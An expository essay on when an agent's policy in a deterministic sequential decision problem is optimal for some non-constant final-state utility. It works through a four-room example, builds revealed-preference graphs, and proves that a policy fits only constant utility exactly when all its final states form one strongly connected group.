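# When is an agent's behaviour optimal for some utility function? Revealed preferences and inconsistent choice in sequential decision problems

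## The question and the setting

Decision theory usually starts from what an agent wants and works out what it should do. Revealed preference theory instead starts from what the agent does, or would do in each situation it could face, and looks for a utility function that would make all of this behaviour optimal. A utility function represents what the agent could want by giving every outcome a number, higher for better. Some behaviour is optimal for many utility functions, but some is optimal only if every outcome gets the same number, which means the agent doesn't care what happens.

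Two states, A and B, are enough to produce behaviour that is optimal only if the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose the agent moves from A to B when it could stay in A, and from B to A when it could stay in B.

Suppose the agent cares only about which state it ends in, and one step remains. In A, it could stay but moves to B, so B must be worth at least as much to it as A. In B, it could stay but moves to A, so A must be worth at least as much as B. Both can hold only if A and B are worth exactly the same to it. Giving the agent more time does not change this. With two steps left, it leaves and comes back, but its rule for the last step is still to leave whichever state it is in.

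The swapping agent resembles an older example from Steve Omohundro, which Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes. A traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. The swapping agent pays no fares, so it wastes no money. The only problem with its behaviour is that no utility function that ranks A and B differently makes both of its moves optimal.

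In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and they assumed that the behaviour they observed was optimal for some reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) contrasts this with the revealed preference approach, which checks whether the behaviour is consistent with maximising any utility function before estimating one. This check needs care because a utility function can fit an agent's behaviour and still be useless, as happens with the swapping agent.

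### States, moves and policies

A slightly larger world illustrates the definitions. It has four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D, with a door between each pair of neighbours. At each step, an agent stays where it is or moves to an adjacent room.

The agent's *state* is the room it is in, and staying there counts as one of its *moves*. Transitions are *deterministic*, meaning that the current state and the move determine the next state. The problem runs for T steps, from time 0 to the *horizon* T, and the state at time T is the *final state*. A *final-state utility* is a function v that gives each final state a number, and the agent earns nothing before then. This restriction matters because *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that if rewards can come at every step, every policy is optimal for some reward function.

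Bellman (1954) described this framework in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Decisions change the state of a system, and the aim is to maximise some function of the final state. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) asked the reverse question for the deterministic case: given a policy, is there a utility function for which it is optimal? They proved a theorem about policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value.

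A *policy* is a rule that specifies which move the agent makes in each state at each time, including states it never visits. The test needs those unvisited states because any single run is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to the room where the run ended and 0 to every other room. Each step kept that final room within reach, so no step was a mistake. Even the swapping agent's behaviour is optimal in this sense over a single run. If it starts in A with two steps to go, it visits B and returns to A, as an agent that wanted to end in A might do with time to spare. The conflict appears only when we compare its rule for A with its rule for B.

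Something similar happens when routes never merge. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out that if the agent always starts in the same place and its possible moves branch like a tree, only one route leads to each final state, so any path is the best way to reach the state where it ends. The four rooms are different because an agent can arrive in B from A, from C or from B itself, and the state doesn't record which. If each state recorded how the agent got there, the row of rooms would become a tree.

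The *reachable set* of a state at a given time is the set of final states the agent can still reach from there. An agent in A with one step left can end in A or B. With two steps left it can also end in C, and with three it can end anywhere. A move can shrink the reachable set but never enlarge it. The agent therefore often chooses between final states several steps before the end, by moving so far from one that it can't get back in time.

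### Working backwards from the end

Given a final-state utility, how does one find the best moves? Trying every sequence of moves gets out of hand quickly. Bellman's method rests on what he named the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. So one can start at the end and work back. Write V(s, t) for the best final utility the agent can still secure from state s at time t. Then

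V(s, T) = v(s),

V(s, t) = max of V(s′, t+1) over all states s′ that the agent can move to from s.

Take the four rooms with a horizon of two steps, and let v(A) = 3, v(B) = 0, v(C) = 1 and v(D) = 2.

| Room | Time 2 (final utility) | Time 1 | Time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At time 1, an agent in B can end in A, B or C, worth 3, 0 and 1, so V(B, 1) = 3. An agent in C can end in B, C or D, worth 0, 1 and 2, so V(C, 1) = 2. Similarly, V(A, 1) = 3 and V(D, 1) = 2. The time 0 column depends only on the time 1 column. At time 0, an agent in C can move to B, stay in C or move to D, where the time 1 values are 3, 2 and 2, so V(C, 0) = 3.

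To get that 3, an agent in C at time 0 has to move into B, the worst room to end in, because the way to A is through B. If the agent is in C at time 1, it can't reach A in time, so its best move is into D. A policy therefore has to be able to depend on the time as well as the state. An agent in A at time 0 has two equally good options, staying put twice or moving into B and back, since both end with 3.

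In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth (2024) applies the same recursion to a larger game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns, each a choice among four operations: double the number if it is divisible by 5 and otherwise leave it unchanged, add 2, subtract 1, or halve it if even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The score depends only on the final number. There are over a million sequences of choices from each starting number, but the backward table needs only a thousand entries besides the final scores. From 23 the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of 23 at time 5 must equal the largest of those four numbers' values at time 6. Wentworth notes that this condition is the same whatever the final scores are. The player's goal sets the final scores, while the conditions on earlier values depend only on which numbers the operations lead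 to. We can therefore ask whether any goal fits a policy without first guessing the goal.

A policy is *optimal at every state and time* for v if, from every state and with any amount of time remaining, the agent moves to a state with the highest available V. Equivalently, the agent always ends in a final state with the highest v among those reachable from the current state in the time remaining. If every move preserves the best attainable value, the agent ends with that value. Conversely, if the agent always ends with the best attainable value, no move can have lowered it.

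The requirement applies even to rooms the agent will never enter, but for each v at least one policy satisfies it, namely one that picks a best next state for every entry in the table. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, prove a counterpart for infinite runs that involve chance. If the values of all policies exist, there is a single policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every state.

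Only the order of the numbers matters here. Change the utilities of A, B, C and D from 3, 0, 1 and 2 to 300, −5, 0 and 7, and every best move stays as it was, because the recursion compares numbers and never adds or averages them. (With chance in the picture this is no longer true.)

### The utility that fits everything

Now let v give every final state the same number, say 5. The recursion fills the whole table with 5s, so all moves tie and every policy is optimal, including the swapping agent's. Because v can always be a *constant utility* like this one, the answer to "is this behaviour optimal for some utility function?" is always yes, which makes the question uninformative. The useful question is whether the policy is optimal for some *non-constant* utility.

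Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. An indifferent agent may do anything, including behave exactly like an agent that has a goal. A procedure guaranteed to identify the indifferent agent would therefore misjudge the agent with the goal. Since observation cannot rule out constant utility, it has to be excluded by stipulation, and there is more than one way to formulate the stipulation.

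One could require the policy to be the *only* optimal one. Vaidyanath's review of Ng and Russell's paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports that they considered this and found that it only partly solves the problem, because it rules out the zero reward but allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Wentworth considers a related rule under which an agent must randomise whenever two options tie, so an agent that never randomises can have no ties. This rule is far too strict in the four rooms, where every policy that never randomises would fail it. With two steps left, staying in A and stepping into B are equally good unless C is worth more than both A and B. Staying in D and stepping into C are equally good unless B is worth more than both C and D. These two exceptions cannot both hold, since one needs C to be worth more than B and the other needs the reverse, so at least one tie occurs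 whatever the utility. The ties occur because the agent has time to spare, and they reveal nothing about the agent.

Under Wentworth's other rule, which is more useful, the agent may break ties however it likes but must never choose a lower value over a higher one, and constant utility does not count. On that basis, a policy is *rationalisable* if it is optimal, at every state and time, for at least one non-constant final-state utility. It is *strictly rationalisable* if it is optimal for a utility that gives every final state a different number. Two routes to the same room may still tie under such a utility. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction for rewards earned at each step, between policies that are optimal for some non-zero reward and policies that are strictly optimal for one.

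Unless all the rooms are connected, ruling out constant utility functions does not rule out every utility function for which all policies are optimal. Suppose the door between B and C is bricked up, and the utility is 1 in A and B and 0 in C and D. Every policy is then optimal, even though the utility is not constant, because no agent can choose between the two halves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cover such cases by calling a reward trivial if all policies score the same under it. When the doors are open, only constant utilities are trivial in this sense. An agent in A with one step left can end in A or B, so every policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal utility. The same holds for B and C, and for C and D.

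In the economics of consumer choice, "rationalisable" means much the same as it does here, except that the definition rules out constant utility functions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), for example, counts a set of purchases as rationalisable if it fits some continuous and increasing utility function, which cannot be constant.

Game theorists use "rationalizable" in a different sense, introduced independently by Bernheim (1984) in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce (1984) in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. A strategy is rationalizable in their sense if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players will do, and that belief allows them only strategies that are themselves best responses to some belief of the same kind, and so on without end. In Bernheim's worked example, one player's fourth strategy is a best response only if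 the opponent might play a particular strategy that no belief could justify, so both strategies are eliminated. The analyst of such a game knows the payoffs and looks for beliefs that would justify a strategy. When a single agent walks between rooms, there are no opponents to hold beliefs about, and the analyst is looking for the payoffs instead.

### Two policies for the four rooms

Two policies in the row of rooms serve as test cases. Each applies the same rule at every time step, whatever the horizon.

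| The agent is in | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P moves it to | B | A | D | D (it stays) |
| Policy Q moves it to | B | A | D | C |

Under both policies, the agent alternates between A and B, as the two-state agent did, and moves from C to D. The policies differ only in D, where the agent stays forever under P and returns to C under Q.

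## Reading preferences off choices between reachable states

Policies P and Q specify moves between neighbouring rooms, but the utility functions being tested rank final states. Deriving a ranking from the moves takes three steps.

1. Find where the policy ends from every state at every time. Write F(s, t) for the final state the agent reaches if it is in s at time t and follows its policy from then on. With no time left, F(s, T) = s. Earlier, F(s, t) = F(s′, t+1), where s′ is the state the policy moves to from s at time t.
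2. List the reachable set of every state at every time. With no time left, it contains only the state itself. Earlier, it combines the reachable sets, one step later, of all the states the agent can move to.
3. For every state and time, draw an arrow from F(s, t) to each of the other final states in the reachable set.

The first step works backwards, like Bellman's recursion, but doesn't take a maximum because the policy already determines the choice. The second step depends only on the doors, not on the policy.

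Each arrow is a *revealed preference*. "x over y" means that from some point the policy ends in x although the agent could have ended in y. Any final-state utility for which the policy is optimal must therefore give x at least as high a value as y, but not necessarily a higher one, since the agent may have been breaking a tie. The final states and the arrows between them make up the *preference graph*. The graph doesn't record when, where or how often an arrow arose, because a single function v has to account for all of them.

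### The arrows of policy P

Under P, the agent swaps A and B, goes from C to D and stays in D. With one step left, this gives:

| The agent is in | It ends in | It could have ended in | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A, B | B over A |
| B | A | A, B, C | A over B, A over C |
| C | D | B, C, D | D over B, D over C |
| D | D | C, D | D over C |

D over C appears twice but counts once, so there are five arrows. With two steps left, the reachable sets are larger and the agent ends in different places:

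| The agent is in | It ends in | It could have ended in | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, B, C | A over B, A over C |
| B | B | A, B, C, D | B over A, B over C, B over D |
| C | D | A, B, C, D | D over A, D over B, D over C |
| D | D | B, C, D | D over B, D over C |

The arrows for B over C, B over D and D over A are new. With one step left, an agent in B can't reach D, so we can't tell from its move how it ranks B and D. With two steps left, it could get to D through C, but it goes to A and back instead, which reveals that it prefers B to D. The preference for D over A also takes two steps to reveal, because A is two doors away from C.

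A problem with a horizon of two steps also contains every situation with one step left, so P has eight arrows. A horizon of three adds an arrow from A to D, because an agent in B with three steps left goes to A, back to B and to A again, although it could have reached D. Longer horizons add no arrows. With a horizon of three, A, B and D already have arrows to all the other rooms, and there can be no arrows from C because the agent never ends there if it has a move left.

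### Comparing one step at a time

Larger problems have larger reachable sets, which are slow to search in full. We only need to consider one deviation at a time, where the agent makes a different move now and then returns to its policy. For each next state s′ that the agent could choose but doesn't, we compare F(s, t), where it actually ends, with F(s′, t+1), where it would have ended. If they differ, we draw an arrow from the first to the second.

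When P is in room B with two steps left, it moves to A and ends in B. If it had stayed in B, it would have had one step left and ended in A. If it had moved to C, it would have ended in D. This gives the arrows B over A and B over D. The other new arrow, D over A, comes from C, where P ends in D but would have ended in A if it had first moved to B.

The full comparison also gave B over C, but this method does not, because no single deviation from B makes the agent end in C. The graph still has a path from B to C, because it contains B over D and D over C. In general, the graph has such a path for every preference that the full comparison gives and this method misses, as a short two-part argument shows.

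Every arrow from a one-step comparison is also an arrow from the full comparison, because the agent can reach the final state F(s′, t+1) from s by moving to s′ and then following its policy.

For the other direction, suppose the agent could have reached y from s at time t, and take any route that would have led it there. For each point on the route, consider the final state the agent would reach if it returned to its policy at that point. This state is F(s, t) at the start of the route and y at the end, when no time remains. Between one point and the next, either it stays the same or a one-step comparison gives an arrow from the earlier final state to the later one. So whenever the full comparison gives an arrow from F(s, t) to y, the one-step comparisons give either the same arrow or a chain of arrows from F(s, t) to y. A final-state utility satisfies all the inequalities from one method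 exactly when it satisfies all those from the other.

In the example, the agent could have gone from B to C and stayed there. It ends in B if it follows P from the start, in D if it goes back to P on reaching C, and in C if it never goes back. The preference arrows between these end states are B over D and D over C.

The one-step shortcut preserves whether chains exist, but not their number or length. Two final states with an arrow in each direction under the full comparison might be connected only through other states under the one-step comparison, so counts of such pairs should use the full comparison.

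The one-step method saves many comparisons when the agent has few moves at a time but many states it could end in. In the number game from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, with a hundred numbers, ten turns and four operations, the policy passes up at most three alternatives at each of a thousand entries, so the method needs at most 3,000 comparisons. Using whole reachable sets could require as many as 77,400, because all hundred numbers might be within reach whenever four or more turns remain. In general, with n states, k moves in each state and T steps, the one-step method needs at most nT(k − 1) comparisons, while the full method can need nearly nT(n − 1). The saving is small for the row of rooms at a horizon of two, where the one-step method needs 12 comparisons instead of 16.

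Wentworth illustrates this kind of local checking with a stored table of Fibonacci numbers, where each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If 3 and 5 are followed by 11, there is an error, whatever the rest of the table contains. A table of values for states can likewise break Bellman's recursion at a single entry. But an observer who has only a policy has no values to check. No single arrow is wrong on its own, so the observer has to look for conflicts between arrows, which may come from different rooms and different times.

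P has an example of this. In the one-step comparisons, P chooses B over D only with two steps left and D over B only with one step left. The proof in *A simple toy coherence theorem* begins with a narrower kind of conflict, in which the policy chooses differently at two states that offer the same pair of next states at the same time. P has that kind of conflict between A and B but not between B and D. Finding the conflict between B and D requires putting the arrows from all times into the same graph, as the proof does later.

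### Why one run is never enough

So far we have assumed that the whole policy is known. An observer sees only runs, and any single run, however long, is optimal for some final-state utility. This is because a run has only one final state, so every arrow it adds to the preference graph starts from that state and none leads back to it.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) argues more broadly that any observed history is consistent with maximising utility, because the utility function could rate that history above all others. Even when utility depends only on final states, showing that an agent's behaviour fits no utility function requires at least two runs with different ends, or knowledge of what the agent would have done elsewhere.

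Two runs are sometimes too few to reveal inconsistent preferences. Wentworth describes a system that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie, even though it could keep what it has each time. All three choices happen at the same time step, in runs that start with different items. Any two of the choices fit a consistent ranking, so an observer has to run the system from all three starting items to detect the cycle.

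In the four rooms, suppose an observer runs P once from each room with a horizon of two. The agent goes A–B–A, B–A–B, C–D–D and D–D–D. It is never in C with one step left, so the observer doesn't learn what it would do there. The observer can still get all eight arrows from these runs by comparing each end with the whole reachable set, which requires only a map of the doors. The one-step method would miss B over D, because it needs to know where the agent would end from C with one step left. So although the one-step method saves computation when the policy is known, an observer who doesn't know the policy needs more data to use it.

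Runs from every room don't always reveal so much. Consider an agent with two steps to take. On the first step, it goes to the nearer end of the row, A or D, or stays there if it starts there. On the second, it stays if it is in A or D, but it would move from B to C and from C to B. Runs started in A, B, C and D end in A, A, D and D, so all four are optimal for a utility of 1 in A and D and 0 in B and C. Yet if the agent were in B with one step left, it would move to C when it could have moved to A, which is a mistake under that utility. No run from the beginning shows this mistake, because the agent is never in B or C with one step left.

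Earlier work on inferring rewards looked for reward functions that make the observed agent's policy optimal in every state at every time. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, require only that the policy earn the highest expected total reward from wherever the agent starts. They prove that what the agent would do in states it never visits is then irrelevant. They argue that this is enough for their purpose, training a new agent with the inferred reward, because the new agent loses nothing by behaving differently in states it never visits.

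This is a good reason to drop the stricter requirement when training an agent, but the weaker requirement is a poor test of whether the agent has consistent preferences. Every policy passes it when moves are deterministic, utility depends only on the final state, and the agent always starts in the same room. An agent meets the stricter requirement only if one ranking of final states could account for everything it would do, including its moves in rooms it never visits.

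Lazzati and colleagues also object that most work on recovering rewards from visited and unvisited states alike assumes the observer can explore the environment and query the agent anywhere. They call this clearly unrealistic for most applications, where the observer has only a fixed set of recorded runs. Even unlimited recordings may never show what some moves lead to, so the observer may not know where every move leads or what the agent would do in every state. They therefore aim for two sets of reward functions, one containing only functions that certainly fit and one leaving out only functions that certainly don't. Someone drawing a preference graph from incomplete records could similarly separate the arrows that the records establish from those that depend on an unknown move or door.

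Wentworth and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed whether the test rules anything out once we know what a policy does in states the agent never visits. Shah had argued that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Wentworth objected that this argument works less well once one specifies the agent's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise. He thought people could often specify this quite well in practice. Shah agreed that the description is not vacuous when it has to cover counterfactual behaviour.

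Shah's original argument qualifies that agreement. He started from a fully known policy and constructed a utility function that gives 1 to whatever move the policy makes after each possible history and 0 to every other move. Such a function exists for every policy, however much one knows about what the agent would do elsewhere. Counterfactual behaviour can therefore help rule out policies only if there is also a limit on what utility may depend on, such as the restriction to final states in the four rooms.

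### Finding out what the agent would do elsewhere

The most direct way to learn an agent's whole policy is to inspect the agent. If it is a program with a table of moves, one can read the table, assuming the table actually controls the agent and its states are the ones the agent distinguishes. Many agents have no such table, or have one too large to read.

Another way is to restart the agent in a different room with a chosen number of steps left. Each restart fills in part of F, including parts that no run from the beginning would reach. Arrows from separate trials can go in the same graph only if the agent's preferences stay the same between trials. An agent that ends in B rather than A on Monday and in A rather than B on Tuesday may have changed its mind or learned on Monday that B was cold, and neither would make its policy inconsistent on either day.

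Restarting also assumes that the observer and the agent agree on which final states are the same. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* imagined an agent that takes prize room A when it enters by the front door and room B when it enters by the side door. These choices conflict only if room A is the same final state whichever door the agent used. If the final state includes the door used, the agent chooses from a different set of final states at each door.

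In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty language models repeated choices between two tasks. Each model faced 900 pairs of questions to answer and 720 pairs of professional tasks, and also chose between shorter and longer versions of the same job. The researchers randomised which option came first, and found that several models had a strong bias towards one position.

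A model that always takes the first option will do x when x comes first and y when y comes first. If the final states are just "did x" and "did y", the procedure draws arrows in both directions between them. Wang and colleagues instead treated position as a separate influence, estimated its size and removed it before scoring the tasks. That is reasonable if the model has an underlying preference between the tasks that the ordering disturbs, but the choices alone don't establish that it does.

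Their models could also choose differently in two identical trials, so the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model instead of drawing an arrow from each choice. It gives each option a score and makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores. The policies in the four rooms are simpler, because one trial from a given room and time shows what the agent does there.

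Asking the agent is cheaper than restarting it and can cover situations that are hard to set up, but it assumes that the agent would do what it says. Wang and colleagues did not want to rely on this assumption, partly because people's stated preferences are known to differ systematically from their choices. In their experiment, a model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to carry it out. For the professional tasks, they cut the response off after 300 tokens (short pieces of text) to save money, but the model did not know this would happen when it chose.

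They also criticise an earlier experiment that described a runaway trolley to a model, told it that it was in control and treated its answer as a revealed preference. In their view, the model was answering a hypothetical question, since it had no good reason to think it faced a real choice. The same objection applies to asking an agent in A what it would do in C, because its answer is only a choice of what to say while in A.

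Finally, the observer can change the building. In the row of rooms, the agent never chooses between A and D with one step left, but a new door between them would create that choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an observer who can choose a series of environments and watch the agent in each. If the observer can decide where each move leads, a small number of experiments, growing only logarithmically, is enough to recover the agent's reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

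For some agents, observing behaviour in two environments can be enough to test whether any reward function fits it, and to identify that function if one does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that randomise in a particular way, so that an observer can infer how much better one move is than another from how often the agent makes each. If the two environments differ in the right respects, either no reward function fits the behaviour in both or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

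This result assumes that the agent has the same reward function in both environments, and combining arrows from two buildings likewise assumes that v is the same in both. For example, an agent that liked A because it was a dead end would no longer like A if it had a second door.

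## What inconsistent choices force: equal values

With one step left, policy P swaps A and B, so its preference graph has an arrow in each direction between them. We call such a pair of final states a *reversal*. For P to be optimal, each state must be worth at least as much as the other, so v(A) = v(B), as with the two-state swapping agent.

In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only for constant utility functions, which give every final state the same value. They also state that these are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences are inconsistent, directly or through a chain, between all final states. It is easy to prove that such policies exist, but whether the description is exact depends on what counts as an inconsistency. A definition that looks only at pairs of states is too narrow.

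### From reversals to constant utility

Equalities chain together. If one reversal forces v(x) = v(y) and another forces v(y) = v(z), then v(x) = v(z), even if the agent never had to choose between x and z. Once the chain includes every final state, only constant utility is left. (For a policy that is only nearly optimal, Wentworth and Lorell note, a conflict limits the difference between two values instead of making it zero.)

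Their example is an agent that always stays where it is, in a world where it could move from any state to any other in a single step. Whichever state it starts in, it passes up all the others. For this to be optimal, each state must be worth at least as much as every other, so they must all be worth the same. With four states, the graph has twelve arrows, one in each direction between every pair.

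The example needs far less freedom of movement than this. Suppose the same agent is in the row of rooms with one step left. In A it reveals A over B, in B it reveals B over A and C, in C it reveals C over B and D, and in D it reveals D over C. It never has to choose between A and C, B and D, or A and D. But its preferences reverse between A and B, B and C, and C and D. Each reversal forces the two rooms to have equal values, so v is constant.

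This behaviour fails the test because a final-state utility can't express a preference for staying wherever the agent starts. The utility v would have to rank A highest when the agent starts in A and B highest when it starts in B, but v is a single function that doesn't depend on the starting state.

Wentworth and Lorell's own proof starts from the agent's next move instead of its final state. Suppose that from each of two states the agent can move to either x or y, arriving at time t, and that it moves to x from one state and to y from the other. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest available V, so V(x, t) = V(y, t). It also achieves the best attainable final value, so V(x, t) = v(F(x, t)), where F(x, t) is the final state the agent would reach from x. The same holds for y. Hence v(F(x, t)) = v(F(y, t)), so the two final states must have equal value even if they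 differ.

For example, under policy P with two steps left, the agent moves from A to B and from B to A, so V(A, 1) = V(B, 1). If it is in A at time 1 it will end in B, and if it is in B it will end in A, so v(B) = v(A), the same equality as before.

The step from next states to final states is necessary because choices that conflict over the next state can still lead to the same final state. Suppose an agent, like P, swaps A and B when it has two steps left, but ends in A from either room when it has one step left. Its earlier moves conflict just as P's do, but V(A, 1) and V(B, 1) both equal v(A), so the equality between them puts no constraint on v.

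### Cycles without reversals

In the proof, an inconsistent preference involves a pair: the agent sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x. The trader from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, which goes from cookie to carrot to pizza and back to cookie, has no preferences of this kind. Any v for which its trades are optimal must satisfy

v(cookie) ≥ v(pizza) ≥ v(carrot) ≥ v(cookie).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so none of the inequalities can be strict and all three items have the same value. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a *cycle*, and a reversal is a cycle of length two. This cycle has length three and contains no reversal. With one step left, the trader chooses between cookie and carrot only when it holds a cookie, between carrot and pizza only when it holds a carrot, and between pizza and cookie only when it holds a pizza. It never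 faces the same pair twice, so it cannot reverse a choice. If these are the only three final states, the policy is optimal only for constant utility, even though a search for inconsistent pairs finds nothing.

A cycle need not make the utility function constant if there are final states outside it. In Wentworth's words, it makes the value function "a little more trivial". Suppose the trader might also start with tea and can swap it for a cookie. If it swaps, the utility can still give 1 to the cookie, the carrot and the pizza and 0 to the tea. If it keeps the tea, the utility can give 1 to the tea and 0 to the other three. Now suppose that it keeps the tea when it could have a cookie, and that it chooses pizza over tea when it holds a carrot. These choices add an arrow from tea to cookie and another from pizza to tea. No single pair is in conflict, but all four items now have to be worth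 the same.

Policy Q from the row of rooms combines reversals with a longer cycle. It swaps A with B and C with D, which with one step left gives these arrows:

| The agent is in | It ends in | It could have ended in | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A, B | B over A |
| B | A | A, B, C | A over B, A over C |
| C | D | B, C, D | D over B, D over C |
| D | C | C, D | C over D |

The reversals force v(A) = v(B) and v(C) = v(D), but no reversal connects one pair of rooms to the other. Even so, no utility that gives the two pairs different values fits the agent's behaviour. If A and B are worth more, the agent makes a mistake in C, where it could move to B but moves to D. If C and D are worth more, it makes a mistake in B, where it could move to C but moves to A.

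In the graph, A is preferred to C, C to D, D to B and B to A. This cycle includes all four rooms, so Q is optimal only for constant utility. The arrows that join the two pairs, A over C and D over B, run in opposite directions but don't form a reversal, because they connect different rooms.

If "inconsistent" means only that the agent has chosen both ways between two final states, then Q and the cookie trader are counterexamples to the "exactly" in the theorem. Both are optimal only for constant utility, but inconsistent pairs don't connect all the final states in either case. Wentworth and Lorell avoid this problem in a remark near the end of their proof. They sort the final states into classes whose members must have equal values, then say that preferences between classes can't form a cycle, "since any cycle would be another inconsistent preference". If cycles count as inconsistent, so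 do Q and the cookie trader, and the theorem is correct. But the remark is easy to miss, and a test programmed from the definition earlier in the proof would pass policies that should fail.

With more time, these particular cycles do produce reversals. Suppose the cookie trader follows the same rule for two steps. If it starts with a cookie, it ends with a pizza though it could have kept the cookie, which reveals a preference for pizza over cookie. Its last-step rule revealed the opposite preference. The other two pairs are reversals by the same reasoning. Under Q with two steps left, an agent that starts in B or C ends where it started, though it could have ended in the other room. This reversal between B and C connects the two pairs of rooms, so with a horizon of two the narrow definition classifies Q correctly.

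In general, if the graph has a cycle in which x is preferred to y, a reversal appears as soon as the agent ends in y with x still within reach. A longer cycle can avoid reversals only as long as the agent never faces that choice, which can easily happen in problems with short horizons or few doors.

Checking only for cycles up to some fixed length isn't enough either, whatever the length. Suppose a hundred items are arranged in a ring and the agent, with one step left, can keep its item or swap it for the next one. If it always swaps, the graph has exactly one arrow into and one arrow out of each item, so the only cycle has length one hundred. Checking for cycles of up to ninety-nine items would find none, even though all hundred items must have the same value.

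Economists also distinguish tests by the length of the cycles they rule out, but they count a cycle against a consumer only if at least one preference in it is strict. As *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) explains, the weak generalised axiom rules out cycles of length two, while the generalised axiom (GARP) rules out cycles of any length. *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions) According to GARP* (2015) gives a series of axioms between these two, one for each whole number k, that rule out cycles of length up to k. GARP is equivalent to imposing all of them.

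### The exact condition

The theorem can be stated without the word "inconsistent". Call a set of final states a *linked group* if arrows lead from each member to every other, directly or through further states, and if no more states can join without breaking this property. (Graph theorists call it a strongly connected component.) A final state that belongs to no cycle is a linked group by itself, so every final state is in exactly one group. Then:

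*A policy is optimal only for constant utility if and only if all final states form one linked group.*

The proof uses the fact that a utility v fits the policy if and only if v(x) ≥ v(y) for every arrow from x to y. This holds because a policy is optimal at every state and time if the agent always ends in a final state with the highest v among those it can reach, and the arrows from F(s, t) represent exactly those comparisons.

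Suppose first that all final states form one linked group. Then for any two of them, x and y, a chain of arrows leads from x to y, and the inequalities along it give v(x) ≥ v(y). Another chain leads from y back to x and gives v(y) ≥ v(x). So v(x) = v(y) for every pair, and v is constant.

For the converse, suppose the final states do not form one linked group. Then there are two final states x and y such that no chain of arrows leads from y to x. Let U contain x and every final state from which a chain leads to x. Any state with an arrow into U has a chain to x, so it is already in U, and no arrow enters U from outside. Now give every state in U the value 1 and every other state the value 0. Only an arrow from a state with value 0 to a state with value 1 could contradict this utility, and such an arrow would enter U from outside. The policy is therefore optimal for this utility, which is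 not constant because x is in U and y is not.

The set U can naturally be read as a goal. A policy is optimal for the utility that gives 1 to states in U and 0 to all others exactly when the agent ends in U whenever it can. A policy is therefore rationalisable if and only if there is some set of final states, neither empty nor complete, in which the agent ends whenever it can. If a policy is optimal for a utility with more than two values, the states with the highest value form such a set. An agent that always stays put in a world where it can go anywhere has no such set, because it would stay in any state outside the set even though it could move inside.

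This suggests two quick checks that don't require finding any groups. If the agent never ends in some final state when it had an alternative, the policy is rationalisable, because that state can have value 0 and all the others 1. If the agent always ends in some final state when it can, the policy is also rationalisable, with value 1 for that state and 0 for the others. So a policy fails only if, for every final state, the agent sometimes ends there when it had an alternative. A failing graph with n final states therefore needs at least n arrows. The cookie trader's graph has this minimum, with three items and three arrows.

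A policy can be rationalisable without meeting either of these checks. Suppose again that someone bricks up the door between B and C, and the agent follows Q. It moves back and forth between A and B, and between C and D, as before, so it both chooses and passes up every room. But it can no longer reach C from B or B from C, so the arrows A over C and D over B disappear. This leaves two linked groups with no arrows between them, and Q is optimal for a utility of 1 in A and B and 0 in C and D.

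As before, every policy is optimal for that utility, so passing the condition this way is uninformative. When a world splits into separate regions, the condition should apply to each region separately. Q then fails in both regions, because the reversal between A and B allows only constant utility on one side of the wall, and the reversal between C and D does the same on the other.

### What a policy leaves free

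The linked groups show whether any non-constant utility fits, and they also describe all the utilities that do. Members of the same group must have the same value. An arrow between two groups shows which value must be at least as high as the other. There are no other conditions, so we can choose one value for each group, as long as the values follow this order.

We can always give every group a different value. We pick a group with no arrow coming in from another group, give it the highest value not yet used, remove it and repeat with the remaining groups. There is always such a group to pick. If every group had an incoming arrow, we could follow arrows backwards from group to group, and since there are finitely many groups, we would eventually return to one we had already visited. The groups in that cycle would really be one group. Wentworth and Lorell use this kind of sort to build their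 non-constant utility. Their utility makes more distinctions than the one in the proof above, which only splits the final states into those worth 1 and those worth 0.

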